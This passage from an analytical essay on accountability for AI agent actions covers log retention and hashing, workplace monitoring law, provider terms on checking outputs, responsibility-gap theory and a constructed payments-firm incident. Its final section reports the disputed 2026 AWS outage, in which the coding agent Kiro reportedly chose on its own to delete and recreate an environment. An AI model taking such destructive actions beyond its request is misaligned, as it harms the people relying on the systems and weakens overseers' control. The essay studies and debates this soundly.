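| Redaction: software removes sensitive passages before saving the text | Passwords and personal data that the software recognizes | The removed passage, which may have caused the agent's mistake |
| Hashing: the log keeps a fingerprint instead of the text | Long texts, and short values if the hash uses a secret key | The content, unless a copy survives elsewhere |
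| Separate access rights: only certain people can open the full text | Everything in it, from most employees | Time, while somebody grants access |
| Staged deletion: the full text goes first and the short record later | Whatever the firm has already deleted | The context of any incident discovered late |

The firm should remove passwords and access keys before saving the log, because no investigator needs a working password to understand an incident. Putting a label such as "credential 14" in place of each one lets a reader see that the same credential appeared in two conversations. Redaction software misses secrets in unusual formats, so if one reaches the log, the firm should replace the credential as well as delete the text.

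Hashing protects short values poorly. If the firm has 3,000 accounts, anyone with the list of account names can hash each one and see which result matches the log. The same method works on redacted text. If the log keeps a message with one name removed, along with a hash of the original message, a reader can try each name in the gap until the hashes match. A keyed hash, which mixes a secret into the calculation, prevents this as long as the reader doesn't have the key.

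Separate access rights preserve the most evidence, but they don't protect against a thief who takes over an authorized account. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each audience its own view of the same action, with one identifier linking the views. A developer might need every step, while a customer whose payment failed needs to know only which action affected them, which organization is responsible and how to have the action corrected.

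Staged deletion works best when it depends on what the action did. The firm could keep the short record of every action for 183 days and the full text for 30, then keep full text for the rest of the period only for actions that changed accounts, firewalls or payments. If those make up 2% of the total, the store needs about 680 GB, less than a fifth of the full amount. After 30 days, the firm would no longer have the prompts behind 49,000 of each day's 50,000 actions.

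A single 30-day limit would be a mistake. In the constructed incident, the firm would have deleted the text behind the September 8 verdict by October 8, but the investigation didn't start until December. The firm also needs a way to suspend deletion as soon as somebody reports an incident. Deleting text needn't break a hash chain if the chain contains only hashes and the text is stored separately.

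### When the record describes employees

The fields that help explain an AI's part in an action also describe the person working with it. The payments firm's record shows when Ruiz worked, how long Ruiz spent on each decision, and which sources Ruiz didn't open. Shi and DiFranzo cite research which found that keeping records for accountability can change how an organization works, raise fears of surveillance, and meet resistance from staff.

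European law restricts this kind of collection. The General Data Protection Regulation requires a firm to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. These duties still apply if the firm replaces "ruiz" with a code that it can link back to Ruiz. In Germany, a works council has the right to decide jointly with the employer on technical systems that monitor employees' behavior or performance.

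Whether employees were told about monitoring also matters. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had monitored an engineer's chat account and dismissed him for using it for personal messages. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect his right to private life, partly because its courts hadn't established whether the employer had warned him about the extent of the monitoring.

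Reusing the record could make the AI Act relevant again. Annex III lists AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behavior as high-risk. A second AI system that used the security assistant's logs to rate analysts would probably be high-risk, even if the assistant itself is not.

The payments firm could reasonably limit use of the timing fields to incident reviews and training, keep them out of routine performance reports, and tell analysts so in advance. Deleting them quickly may not be kinder to employees. If a manager blames Ruiz for the outage, Ruiz's best defence is the entry showing that the screen hid the account names, so Ruiz should be able to obtain it.

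### What provider terms place on users

Companies that sell AI tools mostly make the customer responsible for checking the output. Farrag and Saber read eighteen policy documents from seven providers and found this responsibility stated in several forms.

Cursor's terms make users responsible for evaluating suggestions and for all the risks of using them. Under a separate clause, a user who turns on a feature that runs suggested code without review is solely responsible for the results, including any outage, and for having safeguards, testing and monitoring in place.

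GitHub's terms for individuals require users to review, test and validate output before using it. Anthropic tells people in its consumer terms not to rely on outputs or actions without independently confirming that they are accurate. Its commercial terms make the customer responsible for evaluating whether outputs suit the purpose. Replit's terms disclaim responsibility for accuracy but don't assign anyone a duty to check.

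The wording can depend on the customer. GitHub's separate AI terms for large customers contain none of the 21 expressions that Farrag and Saber searched for, such as "review" and "validate". A large customer may still have a duty to check, because the law can impose one even if the contract doesn't. But a firm can't assume that the terms for individual developers apply to it.

These terms also fit agents poorly. The AI section of GitHub's terms for individuals describes a service that receives input and returns output. It doesn't use the word "agent", though GitHub sells an agent that opens pull requests. The closest provision elsewhere in those terms covers machine accounts, whose owner is ultimately responsible for what the machine does. None of the eighteen documents mentions steps such as approving or merging a code change.

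A user who hands the checking to another AI probably remains responsible for it. Cursor's approval agent, for example, does the evaluation that Cursor's terms leave to the user. Farrag and Saber see no contradiction in this on an ordinary reading of the contract, because delegating a duty doesn't necessarily end it. A customer can therefore pay Cursor to perform a duty that Cursor itself imposed, and still be responsible for the result.

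Contracts only partly determine who is liable. The "user" is usually the organization, so Cursor's terms wouldn't by themselves make an employee such as Ruiz pay for anything. Contracts also don't bind outsiders who were harmed, and some laws limit how much liability a provider can shift to its customers.

### What the record proves about each party

After the investigation in the constructed incident, the firm knows much of what each party did. People would argue about the right-hand column of the table below.

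| Party | What the record supports | What it leaves to law or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ruiz | Approved twelve accounts in nine seconds and opened no source | Whether the firm gave Ruiz enough time and information to do better |
| Okafor | Approved rule 12 in March, with no end date and no exception for payment systems | Whether a careful person would have foreseen the danger |
| Network team | Moved the payment servers in July and left the inventory unchanged | Whether anybody had made the inventory part of the team's job |
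| Payments firm | Let the playbook act unattended and put the account names behind a link | Whether this was negligent, and what the firm owes its customers |
| Model provider | Supplied the version that answered, and its previous version did much the same in reruns | Whether it should have warned customers about outdated inputs |

No single row explains the outage. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on managing the risks of agents, say responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and the open-source projects they rely on. They are writing about preventing harm, but the same spread makes it hard to assign blame afterwards. It also suits everyone involved, because each party can blame another.

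Similarly, Shi and DiFranzo describe accountability as a procedure in which somebody can question the responsible party, judge the answer and require a correction. A log is only evidence in that procedure. Of the 63 documents about agents that they examined, only one clearly showed a way for users or affected people to challenge an action. If the payments firm gives its customers no way to complain, its log will mainly benefit the firm.

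### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly answer for certain actions of a machine. In *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) starts from the common idea that people are responsible only for what they could foresee and control. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Neither of them can then fairly be blamed for what it does, and the machine can't bear the blame either.

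The argument is strongest for a single decision, because nobody at the payments firm could have predicted that the assistant would pick that subnet at 02:16. But people can often foresee a kind of failure and its rate without foreseeing each instance. If the firm's records show that one in a hundred automatic changes to critical systems fails, whoever allows the next thousand should expect about ten failures. A person who knowingly relies on an unpredictable system can answer for choosing to do so.

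Records of past failures, test results and warnings can therefore narrow the gap, because they show what the person who approved a rule could have known at the time. They can't close it, since a new model may fail in a way no earlier one did, and somebody still has to decide how much foresight to expect.

Matthias worries that nobody will be responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) describes almost the opposite danger, that organizations will too easily find somebody to hold responsible. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame despite having had little real control. This would protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

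Ruiz fits Elish's description uncomfortably well, because Ruiz's was the only human name in the original log. Adding more fields could make this worse, because "nine seconds" and "no source opened" look damning when read alone. The record also has to include the limits on Ruiz's control, such as the hidden names and the number of other proposals that arrived that night. Farrag and Saber see a similar risk in coding tools, where the setup often determines how much control the nearest person has.

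Firms should still hold people accountable, because a person can explain a decision, apologize, pay compensation and act differently next time, and can weigh all of that before deciding. An agent can't do this in a way that would satisfy someone whose wages arrived late. Accepting "the AI did it" as an answer would also give firms a reason to automate the decisions they'd rather not defend.

The better response to Elish is to hold the right people accountable, and often they are not the people at the screen. Before anything goes wrong, a firm can name an owner for each automated rule and give that person the power to change or suspend the rule. Romanchuk and Bondar, whose work Farrag and Saber summarize, use the term "responsibility vacuum" for a decision over which no one had both authority and capacity. The batch at 02:14 may be an example, because Ruiz had the authority to approve it but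 perhaps not the time or information to judge it.

A drawback of this approach is that an owner may have to answer for a failure that no reasonable person would have prevented. That seems unfair if the owner is dismissed for it, but much less unfair if the owner has to explain what happened and fix the rule while the firm pays for the damage.

### The Amazon outage

A public dispute in 2026 concerned these distinctions. In February, the *Financial Times* reported that a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had been interrupted for 13 hours the previous December, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

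Amazon rejected that explanation in a public reply. It attributed the interruption to user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. According to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon also said the interruption affected only the service that shows customers their costs, in one region of mainland China.

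Each account deserves some caution. Amazon sells Kiro and has a reason to protect its reputation, while readers can't examine what the newspaper's sources saw. Neither side published the log entries. These fields would have settled most of the facts:

| Question | Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Did Kiro or the engineer issue the deletion? | Origin | It shows whether an agent acted at all, and for whom |
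| Did somebody ask for a deletion, or did Kiro choose it? | Context identifier, leading to the request and the steps after it | If the engineer asked for it, "AI error" is hard to defend |
| Did the engineer see and accept that exact command? | Influence mode, with the arguments and what the screen displayed | A general permission to fix a problem differs from consent to delete an environment |
| What did the engineer's role allow, and who had approved that access? | Grant and final authority | It shows whether the permissions were wrong, and who could have corrected them |

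Suppose the record showed that the engineer had asked for a small repair, that Kiro chose deletion, and that excessive permissions let the command run without further approval. Both accounts would then be right, because either a different choice by Kiro or narrower permissions would have prevented the outage. Investigators use this test to identify causes, so they would count both the choice and the permissions as contributing causes.

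If the engineer had instead read a clear request to delete the environment and accepted it, Amazon's account would be much stronger, although Kiro would still have made a bad proposal. Investigators couldn't determine from the record alone which contribution should be called an "error", because that depends on what Amazon could reasonably expect of its agent and its engineer. People who agree on every log entry may still disagree about those expectations.

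Amazon's claim about other tools is easier to test. With the model's identity and configuration, its engineers could have rerun the task in a copy of the environment and compared the results with those of people and ordinary scripts given the same permissions. If Kiro deleted the environment far more often, its involvement would be hard to call a coincidence. Amazon says it has since required a second person to review access to production systems, which makes sense whichever account is right.
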